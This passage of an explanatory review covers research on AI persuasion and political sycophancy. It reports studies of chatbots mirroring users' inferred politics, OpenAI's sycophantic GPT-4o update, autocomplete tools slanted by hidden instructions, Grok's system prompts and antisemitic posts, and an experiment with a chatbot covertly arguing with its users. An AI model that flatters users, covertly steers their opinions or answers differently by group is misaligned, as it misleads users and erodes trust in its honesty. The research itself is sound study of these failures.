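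The evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things is stronger. In the first experiment, instructions to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but were about as good as the others at getting signatures. In the second, giving information was among the best approaches for changing attitudes but produced the fewest signatures of the eight tested. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. The most effective instructions let the model choose freely among all the techniques. How much participants said they had learned correlated at about 0.86 with the effects on attitudes in both experiments, and hardly at all with the effects on signing.

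Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore gain a lot from a chatbot that changed nobody's opinion but got sympathisers to do something they would otherwise have put off.

In the experiment where the AI raised more money than Save the Children canvassers, participants also rated it higher on all seven ways of motivating a donation that Hackenburg and colleagues asked about, although its instructions covered only one of them. The largest gap was on making a concrete plan to give. But people who enjoyed a conversation may have rated their partner highly on everything, so the ratings don't show what worked. The researchers limited the speed and length of the AI's writing only in the experiment on opinions, so it is not known whether a slower, briefer AI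 would still have raised more money than the canvassers.

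## Assistants that adopt the user's opinions

The chatbots that out-argued debaters and canvassers had instructions to take a particular side. An ordinary assistant usually has no such instructions, but users often reveal their own side, and the assistant may lean towards it. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or consistent. A sycophantic assistant may tell a supporter of gun control that the evidence favours restrictions and tell an opponent that it doesn't, and neither will see the other's answer.

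### How a model infers a user's politics

A user's messages can hint at their politics, much as the phrase "death tax" did in the newspaper letters. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) scripted users who gave opinions on a single subject, without naming a party or an ideology, and then asked six AI systems to guess their political position on a scale from 0 to 10. On abortion, Catalan independence and climate change, all six systems put the users in the right order. Each step in a user's views, such as from undecided to mildly liberal, moved the guess by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

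The clues can also come from facts about the user that ChatGPT stored in earlier conversations, or from custom instructions the user wrote for every chat. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used both to give ChatGPT four opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. Its answers mentioned the economy and local matters more often for the "Republican", and democracy and global matters more often for the "Democrat". With three accounts and eight questions, the experiment is too small to measure the size of the effect.

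Larger audits have found similar results. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok adjusted their answers on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety to simulated users who never stated their ideology. According to Penn State, models mirrored users' political views more when they could infer those views accurately from the conversation.

### Why training on approval rewards agreement

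A model that guesses correctly about a user can still disagree with them. The habit of agreeing comes partly from post-training. Developers commonly ask a model for several answers to the same prompt and have people rank them. They train a reward model to predict these rankings, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, and even a weak preference can have a large effect. If raters choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time, the reward model learns to give agreement a small bonus. Training then repeatedly pushes the language model towards higher scores, so it may end up choosing the agreeable answer far more than 55% of the time. Timoneda connects this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

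The best-known public example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on Friday 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

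OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how that can happen:

total reward = (weight of main signal × main score) + (weight of user ratings × user score)

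| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| User score | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Total with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Neither reply has changed, and the main signal still prefers the candid one. But with more weight on user ratings, training now favours flattery.

OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small share of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. This was poor reassurance, because the trial relied on the same kind of approval that had probably helped cause the problem. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

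This explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data, and it gave no figures for how much each contributed. User ratings are therefore a likely cause of the sycophancy, but outsiders can't tell how important they were.

### A stated opinion, a group label and an assigned role

A model might react to the opinions users state or to the kind of person they seem to be. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two. They used GPT-4.1 to write 450 policy dilemmas and a short news item for each, with evidence for both sides. They then asked 13 models for an opinion on each item.

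In the baseline condition, the model saw only the news item. In the others, the team added a description of the user as one of nine American political types from the Pew Research Center, a first-person opinion on the issue, or both. The types ranged from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". A panel of three language models scored every reply from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right).

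The label alone shifted all 13 models towards the views they associated with that type of user. Most models also moved towards a stated opinion. But the models that reacted most to labels tended to react least to opinions, with a correlation of −0.76 across the 13. The table shows the gap between a model's average shift for right-leaning users and its average shift for left-leaning ones:

| Model | Gap with a label only | Gap with an opinion only |
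|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative number means Kimi moved away from the user's stated opinion. It may have been presenting the side the user had left out. Kimi would have appeared resistant to sycophancy in a test that used only stated opinions, although it changed its answers drastically in response to a conservative label.

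The labels might have had a smaller effect if users had mentioned their politics in passing. The example prompt that Fu and colleagues reproduce describes the model as "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below". A model could reasonably treat this as an instruction to tailor its answer. The team moved the label into the user's message for two of the models and still found a significant effect, so the label's position in the prompt cannot be the only cause.

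When a user had both a label and an opinion, the combined shift was close to the larger of the two separate shifts and smaller than their sum. When the label and the opinion conflicted, models sometimes followed the label. Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B moved almost 7 points to the right when a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion. They were responding to a stereotype of the user instead of what the user said, much as simulated partisans reproduce a party's typical views. The three judges agreed less about replies in this condition, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

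A stated opinion made the replies more visibly one-sided than a label did. The share of replies that left out one side's facts or arguments was 9% in the baseline condition, 20% with a label and 28% with an opinion. Users may therefore find it harder to notice when an assistant leans towards their supposed group than when it leans towards their stated opinion.

Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political role through the system prompt, to test whether a model playing a conservative can resist a left-wing user. The role mostly set the model's starting position, and the user moved it from there by about as much as without a role. The choice of role explained between 11% and 25% of the variation in the answers' political position. The presence of a role explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users moved the answers.

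Suppose a model without a role scores −1 on an issue, and left-wing users move it to −4. A conservative role might raise its starting score to +4, but left-wing users would still move it about 3 points, to +1. The reply would remain right of centre, but the model would have shifted just as far towards the user. Assigning a model a firm political character is therefore a poor defence against sycophancy.

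The experiment covered single replies on American politics. On 100 replies to users with both a label and an opinion, the judges' average scores correlated at 0.63 with human ratings. That is good enough to detect broad patterns but not to rank models with similar scores.

### Six assistants after seven turns of conversation

Timoneda's audit looked more like ordinary use. Each scripted user greeted the assistant, explained why a subject was on their mind, gave their views over three turns, summed up and said thanks. Only the opinions in these seven messages differed between users. The user then asked a test question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer without saying which answer they wanted.

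Timoneda ran 7,500 of these conversations, 50 for each combination of system, subject and type of user. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, xAI's Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-5.5 and Claude also scored the answers, but the main results held when he used either one's scores alone. He counted answers that described both sides without endorsing a view as refusals, so the refusal rates below include many long, polite answers.

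For abortion, the scale runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). As a harmless comparison, he also had users discuss whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The table multiplies his estimate of the change per step by the number of steps, to show how far the answers moved between users at opposite ends:

| System | Abortion answers refused | Movement on abortion (points) | Movement on pizza (points) |
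|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | No answers | 7.6 |

Every system adapted its answers about pizza to the user. Gemma refused to take a side on abortion in all 900 of its answers, but it readily changed its answers about pineapple. Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a policy, not an inability to adapt. This is reasonable, though outsiders can't tell how much of the restraint comes from written rules, from training or from filters added afterwards.

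GPT-5.5's answers on abortion averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative users. Its first answers to users who had revealed nothing averaged 6.8. It moved towards both groups, but it agreed firmly with liberals and only offered conservatives a compromise. When Grok answered, its answers ranged from about 0 for strong conservatives to 4 for strong liberals, so even its most liberal answers leaned towards restriction.

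An assistant can also treat users differently by taking a position with some and declining to with others. Claude took a position in 35% of its responses to strongly conservative users but only 3% of those to everyone else. A user it declines has no way of knowing that it took a position for someone with different politics.

The estimates for systems that usually refused are less certain because they depend on the small minority of conversations that produced an answer. Claude's estimate comes from 65 answers. Timoneda checked whether the movement could result from which conversations produced an answer. The results for abortion held up for the other systems that gave answers, but not for Claude.

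Five of the six systems kept the same position for every user on whether climate change is real and serious and whether Nazism was wrong, and Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. Grok was also the only system that followed the user's views on abortion when answering questions about gun control, which the user had not mentioned before. Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while the later Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. A developer can therefore change which users its assistant agrees with by releasing a new version, and users may not notice.

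### A chatbot that gives way in an argument

An assistant may also drift towards the user's opinion even when instructed to disagree. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 266 Americans either to read a statement against their opinion on one of 50 controversial topics or to debate a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to oppose them. The debates lasted at least ten minutes. Half of the chatbots had personal details about the participant, including age, occupation and earlier opinions.

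On a five-point scale, the standard chatbots moved an average of 1.19 points from their original position and the personalised ones moved 1.48. People who talked with them changed their ratings by 0.87 and 0.93 points respectively. These figures count movement in either direction. People who only read a statement changed their ratings by 0.75 points, and neither chatbot had a significant effect beyond that. In 89 of the 166 debates, the gap between the two sides narrowed mainly because the chatbot moved, and in 36 mainly because the person did.

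This doesn't contradict the large experiments in which chatbots changed people's minds. The control group here also read an opposing argument, and with about 80 people per group, a modest effect of conversation could easily go undetected.

The chatbots' own movement is clearer, though its size is uncertain. The researchers asked each chatbot to rate its opinion after the debate but took its opening position from its instructions. A chatbot may have given a less extreme rating than they assumed even before the debate. Jiang and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that personalisation amplified the movement of both chatbots and people. The difference between the two kinds of chatbot was only about one and a half times its standard error, and the difference between the two groups of people was smaller still.

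### What agreement does to opinions

A chatbot that agrees with every user may push people apart, while one that argues for one side moves everyone in the same direction. Suppose half of a group rates a policy at 30 out of 100 and the other half at 70. If an agreeable chatbot moves the first half to 25 and the second to 75, the gap between them grows from 40 points to 50. Average support stays at 50, so an experiment that measured only the average would show no effect.

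*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. After brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots, people held more extreme opinions and were more certain of them. Chatbots that challenged people's beliefs had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

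Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. People who judge an assistant's neutrality by how fair it feels may therefore trust it most when it takes their side.

Rathje and colleagues attributed the more extreme opinions to the chatbots presenting facts on only one side, and the greater enjoyment to the chatbots validating the user. The finding about one-sided facts fits the persuasion experiments, in which chatbots that supplied more facts tended to change opinions more. In both cases the chatbot argues for one side, but a sycophantic chatbot argues for the side the user already favors.

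An experiment with spoken conversations also points to a difference between pleasing people and changing their opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to place their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). They randomly assigned people to talk for up to 12 minutes with a GPT-4o voice assigned one of these positions, to talk with a voice assigned no position, or to record their views without an AI. The voices with a position had no instructions to persuade.

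Compared with the control group, the "not far enough" voice moved opinions 0.96 points in its direction, and the "too far" voice moved them 0.38 points in the opposite direction. The voice without a position moved opinions 0.37 points towards "not far enough", an example of a slant that doesn't depend on the user.

Another language model then assessed from the transcripts whether each conversation was sycophantic, for example because the voice softened its disagreement until it no longer challenged the user. It classified 98% of conversations with the neutral voice as sycophantic, and 87% with each of the other voices. People in the sycophantic conversations felt more positive, thought the AI shared more of their views and rated it as more persuasive. But sycophancy had no detectable relationship with how far opinions moved, either on average or depending on a person's initial view.

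This is weaker evidence than the random comparison between voices, because the researchers did not assign sycophancy, and only about one conversation in ten lacked it, which left few for comparison. They also counted a voice as sycophantic when it disagreed very gently, whereas the chatbots in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues supplied arguments for the user's side. Frantzi and colleagues' result suggests that politeness alone adds little persuasion, but it doesn't show that agreeing with people's opinions is harmless.

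The voices also differed in how they argued. The "not far enough" voice offered new evidence in 98% of conversations and addressed the reasons of 83% of the users who disagreed with it. The "too far" voice offered new evidence in 88%, but addressed the reasons of only 25% of the users who disagreed with it, and often hedged or changed the subject. People still rated the voices about equally persuasive. With only one topic and one model, it's unclear whether GPT-4o was worse at defending a position that conflicted with its training or whether there were fewer good arguments for that position.

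### Advice about other people

Users also ask assistants to judge their behaviour, often giving only their own side of a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. The preprint of the same title (2025) describes two of the designs. In one, 804 people read a hypothetical dilemma and then an AI reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with most people's judgement. In the other, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. A single interaction with the sycophantic AI made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. They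 also felt less empathy, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

Part of the difference may have come from the non-sycophantic model, whose replies may have lowered people's confidence by telling them they had behaved badly. The comparison therefore can't show how much the flattering replies raised confidence, but someone choosing between two assistants only needs to know the total difference. Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy* reports that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, which is a plausible reason for the effect. Participants nevertheless rated these replies as better and more trustworthy. If companies train on such ratings, they will reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

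Longer use may also change how people see their friends and family. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave participants immediate emotional support, but over time they felt that interacting with other people took more effort and was less satisfying. When participants could choose a reply style, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

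Training a model to sound warm may make it less accurate, even when nobody asks it to agree. In separate work, Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer and found that they made more errors than the original versions. This result concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a warm voice changes what users believe.

The same gap matters for companion chatbots, which speak as a friend or partner and may talk with one person every day. *GermanPartiesQA*, a 2025 benchmark by Batzner and colleagues that Fu and colleagues cite, tests commercial language models and AI companions for political alignment and sycophancy. Such a benchmark can show whether a companion repeats its user's politics, but not whether the user's politics change. A ten-minute debate with an unfamiliar chatbot also can't show what months of conversation with a trusted one would do. To find out, researchers would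 have to randomly assign people to companions that agree or disagree with them and follow their opinions for as long as the relationship lasts.

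## Slanted summaries and writing suggestions

An assistant that mirrors its users gives different people different answers. A chatbot can also have a slant that is much the same for everyone, meaning that it consistently leans one way in what it selects or stresses. Readers have little reason to look for a slant in an autocomplete suggestion or a summary of a historical event, because neither looks like an attempt to persuade.

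### A strike and a student protest

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,912 Americans read about two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968, led by the Third World Liberation Front, that demanded university courses on the histories of students of colour.

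The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three kinds written by GPT-4o (default, liberal or conservative). For the default summaries, they told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative ones, they used survey data to give it political opinions, much as others have done to simulate partisans. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

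| Summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

GPT-4o's default summaries made opinions slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, a difference equivalent to about 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If the four groups were equal in size, the margin of error is just under 0.1 points on the five-point scale, so the effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The comparison measures only the difference between the two sources, so it can't show that Wikipedia is neutral.

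The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by about the same amount (0.21, 0.18 and 0.19 points). The conservative summaries moved conservatives by 0.17 points but had no significant effect on the other two groups. The default summaries had no significant effect in any group. That may be because each group was much smaller than the whole sample, but a further analysis gave moderate support for no effect at all. Since an overall effect requires an effect in at least one group, the evidence for the default slant is fragile.

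Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have worked against the model's own tendencies. In further tests, GPT-4o also tended to frame other events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even without the historian role. But a simpler explanation for the asymmetry may be that both events in the experiment were protests from the left, so a conservative summary had to present the protesters unfavourably, which may be harder to do convincingly while keeping to the facts.

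### How accurate text can mislead

A summary leaves out most of what happened, so its writer has to choose what to include. Suppose there are 20 true and equally important facts about a dock strike, ten that favour the strikers and ten that count against them, and the summary has room for five. The writer mentions that wages had not risen for two years, that the strikers kept hospitals supplied, that nobody was hurt, that other unions sent money, and that some food spoiled on the docks. All five facts are true, but a reader who takes them as a fair sample will conclude that the strikers were mostly in the right.

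Choosing five of the 20 facts at random would produce at least four in the strikers' favour about 15% of the time, so one such summary is weak evidence of a slant. A model that wrote them every time would be slanted. Emphasis can also slant a summary, even if it leaves nothing out. "The strikers kept hospitals supplied, though some food spoiled" gives a different impression from "Food spoiled on the docks, though the strikers kept hospitals supplied".

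Wikipedia and GPT-4o differ in style as well as slant, so a cleaner test varies only the slant of AI text. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results with an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms of a topic. Participants' attitudes moved towards the side their summary stressed.

A summary can also be less slanted than what the reader would otherwise have read. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles, produced by the AI tools in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. The articles came from 15 news outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. The summaries were broadly accurate and less politically biased than the articles. This is consistent with the history experiment,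 because a summary can be to the left of an encyclopedia and still be less biased than a partisan newspaper. The audit did not measure how the summaries affected readers' opinions.

AlphaGalileo's press release *AI's hidden bias* calls the effects the history team found "modest" but able to "compound" with frequent use. This is possible, but people who read many summaries may also get used to the slant, or read about the same subjects elsewhere. The experiment measured opinions only once, straight after the reading.

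### An autocomplete with a view of its own

An autocomplete tool sends a language model the text someone has written so far and displays the model's continuation, which the writer can accept by pressing a key. Whoever runs the tool can slant its suggestions toward an opinion by adding a hidden instruction to the text before the model receives it.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues did this with GPT-3 in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. Everyone else saw a suggestion about a second and a half after they stopped typing, spelled out letter by letter as if a co-author were writing. The software put a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling GPT-3 to explain either why social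 media is good for society or why it is bad.

One instruction was not enough, because when a participant argued strongly for the other side, the suggestions followed the participant. The weighted average over possible speakers explains why. Suppose that the instruction is nine times as likely to come before a supporter's text as a critic's, and that a critic is four times as likely as a supporter to write each of the participant's critical sentences:

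| Text the model receives | Weight on a supporter of social media |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.90 |
| Hidden instruction and two critical sentences | 0.36 |
| The same, with the instruction repeated before the last sentence | 0.84 |

Jakesch and colleagues solved the problem in a similar way, by inserting a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the tool suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% of its suggestions for finishing a sentence the participant had begun.

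The suggestions changed what people wrote. Those with the favourable tool were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical tool were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the effect remained among people who spent four to six minutes writing, and participants wrote an average of 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

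The tools affected people's own opinions less than their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable tool said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each tool moved survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations and the opinions expressed in posts by about 0.5. People evidently wrote some things that they did not later endorse.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended the work to more political subjects and published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and some of them saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with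 felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions leaned left or right depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the tool completed the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

Opinions moved almost half a point towards the tool's side on a five-point scale. The second experiment had also measured people's opinions weeks earlier, and compared with those answers, the people who used the tool had moved while the control group had not. The shift is more than twice as large as the one from the liberal history summaries, but the writing suggestions argued openly for a position, and the questions afterwards were about that same position. Neither experiment checked whether the change lasted.

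### Whether people noticed

Most participants did not notice the slant. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of people who shared the view favored by the tool's suggestions thought the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of people who disagreed with that view. These groups are approximate because the team asked about earlier opinions only at the end, when using the tool had slightly shifted people's answers to that question too. In the later experiments, about three-quarters of users called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the tool had influenced them.

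In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift, though they had expected a warning to help. The team could have missed a small benefit because it divided its participants among several conditions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning might need to appear alongside each suggestion. It may also need to be more specific, like the conversations that corrected GPT-4o's false claims about conspiracy theories, because a general warning gives writers no reason to doubt any particular argument.

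### Persuaded by the tool, or by their own essay

The suggestions may have changed opinions because they contained good arguments that people had not considered. Or people may have come to believe what they had written. Psychologists have long known that getting people to argue for a position can move them towards it. According to self-perception theory, people partly work out their opinions from their own behaviour, so someone who has just written three sentences in favour of testing may conclude that they favour it. In cognitive dissonance theory, the same shift comes from the discomfort of having written something one doesn't believe.

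Jakesch and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that arguments were the whole explanation, but neither is strong. The first was that they expected good arguments to work gradually, whereas posts favoured the tool's side from the first sentence. But the tool could supply part of that sentence, so this is weak evidence of when the writer's opinion changed. The second was that most people were unaware of any influence, but someone who finds an argument convincing will probably think it is balanced.

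The first of the later experiments included a better test, in which one group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the tool. Their opinions moved less than those of people who received suggestions as they wrote, so the arguments alone do not account for the full effect. But people also saw the list only once, while the suggestions appeared repeatedly and fitted whatever sentence the writer had started.

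Another result seems to favour the arguments. About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted as well. They may have written the AI's ideas in their own words. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated tool, playing back each session on screen so that the writer could explain every decision. They also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions.

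The writers often began judging suggestions before they had worked out what they wanted to say. A suggested idea then became the starting point for sentences of their own. They felt in full control because they could delete or edit the text. In the logs, a suggestion on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the finished essay, even after allowing for text that the writer had accepted directly. This last result is weakened by the fact that the tool based its suggestions on what people had already typed. Someone whose essay was already moving towards teenage depression would have been more likely to see a suggestion about it, and to write about it anyway.

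The two explanations may therefore be hard to separate. Williams-Ceci also mentions biased scanning, in which writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind and crowds out the others. The evidence fits this at least as well as it fits the idea that people infer their opinions from their essays. Biased scanning would explain why ignoring the suggested words gave no protection, and why a warning did not help people who had already stopped looking for other arguments. Researchers could isolate the effect of writing by showing all participants the same suggestions at the same pace and randomly assigning only half of them to write. Mor Naaman, a co-author of both the 2023 and 2026 experiments, writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, a precaution that makes sense under any of these explanations.

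The finished text may also affect other people, who will take it for the user's own opinion. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 writers each wrote a paragraph on a political proposal, then edited an AI-written one until it reflected their view. More than 10,000 readers, who did not know which was which, rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities. Their impressions of the same person differed systematically between the two versions, so editing didn't fully restore the writer's own voice, even though that was the task.

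### Training data, post-training and instructions

The experimenters slanted their writing tools on purpose, but GPT-4o wrote liberal history by default, without being told to. Such a slant can come from pre-training text or from post-training, and an operator can add to it with a system prompt. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps show what post-training changed, and running the same chatbot with and without a system prompt shows what the prompt changed.

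In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined three families of open models whose training data is public. They used language models to classify hundreds of thousands of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents had a political lean, but in every collection the left-leaning documents outnumbered the right-leaning ones, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one. The largest imbalance was in example conversations for post-training. In a test on news articles, the classifier missed more of the left-leaning articles than of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be greater.

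The team then scored the documents on eight policy issues:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 60 documents support stricter migration rules and 40 oppose them, the stance is 0.2. To score the models comparably, the researchers asked them to respond to 239 statements from European voting guides. They collected 2,160 answers to each statement, using different wordings and repeated runs. The models' stances correlated with those of the data at 0.88, and the link was already present in most of the base models.

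This suggests that much of the slant comes from pre-training. But with only eight issues, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.5. The stances in the pre-training collections were also very similar, so the comparison can't show whether a model trained on more conservative text would give more conservative answers.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about geopolitical questions, such as whose military action was justified. It traces the bias to post-training and finds that the language of the prompt can amplify it. Both results may be right. A base model can learn from the many arguments about welfare and the environment on web pages, while a developer's choices may matter more for answers about international conflicts. GPT-4o's training data is not public, so outsiders can't trace the slant in its history summaries to pretraining or post-training.

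An operator's influence is easier to isolate. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July 2025, changes to the prompt had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those on government and the economy. A business version of Grok without these prompts gave much more neutral answers. The system prompt therefore caused most of the rightward slant, but it did not override the model's existing left lean on abortion and discrimination.

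### What xAI said about Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a software update had accidentally added old instructions to Grok's current ones at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. They stayed in place for 16 hours, until xAI switched the chatbot off on X.

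xAI says it found the cause by running experiments to see which instructions produced the behaviour. It blamed three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings it found in a thread, including hate speech.

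None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and two concern only style. The role-play account helps explain how they could change the content so much. A model that has to sound like a person who belongs in a thread will give more weight to the kinds of people already posting there, and some of those threads contained extremists. This resembles a model agreeing with an individual user, except that Grok was matching a whole conversation in public.

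The company's account is plausible, but the company is explaining its own mistake. *Groks instructies*, an unofficial copy of the statement, includes xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", but PolitiFact points to Grok's training material as well as its instructions. xAI's claim is too strong if it means the model played no part, since the same three lines might have had a milder effect on a model with different training. The Decoder reports that xAI had deliberately instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers by 6 July, the day before the faulty update. Removing the old instructions may have ended the worst posts without removing the slant xAI intended.

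Neither xAI nor the New York Times measured whether Grok's answers changed anyone's opinions. Grok's open praise for Hitler may well have repelled most people who saw it. The milder slant in its ordinary political answers could have had more influence because fewer readers would have noticed it.

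## Eight weeks of covert argument, and the 2026 US elections

The experiments with summaries and writing suggestions measured opinions after a single sitting, but a slant that users don't notice might add up over months. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) reports a field experiment that followed people for eight weeks. It tested a situation close to one that many people fear, in which a chatbot covertly influences its users' political views while helping them with other things.

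Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified version of the chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Kalla registered his plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most striking of many possible analyses afterwards.

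| Treatment | Effect on attitudes (standard deviations) | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The open conversation makes the small covert effect much more informative, because it shows that people can change their minds about this policy. The open conversation's effect is also about as large as the biggest ones in the American survey experiments that Kalla ran with Chen and colleagues, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade.

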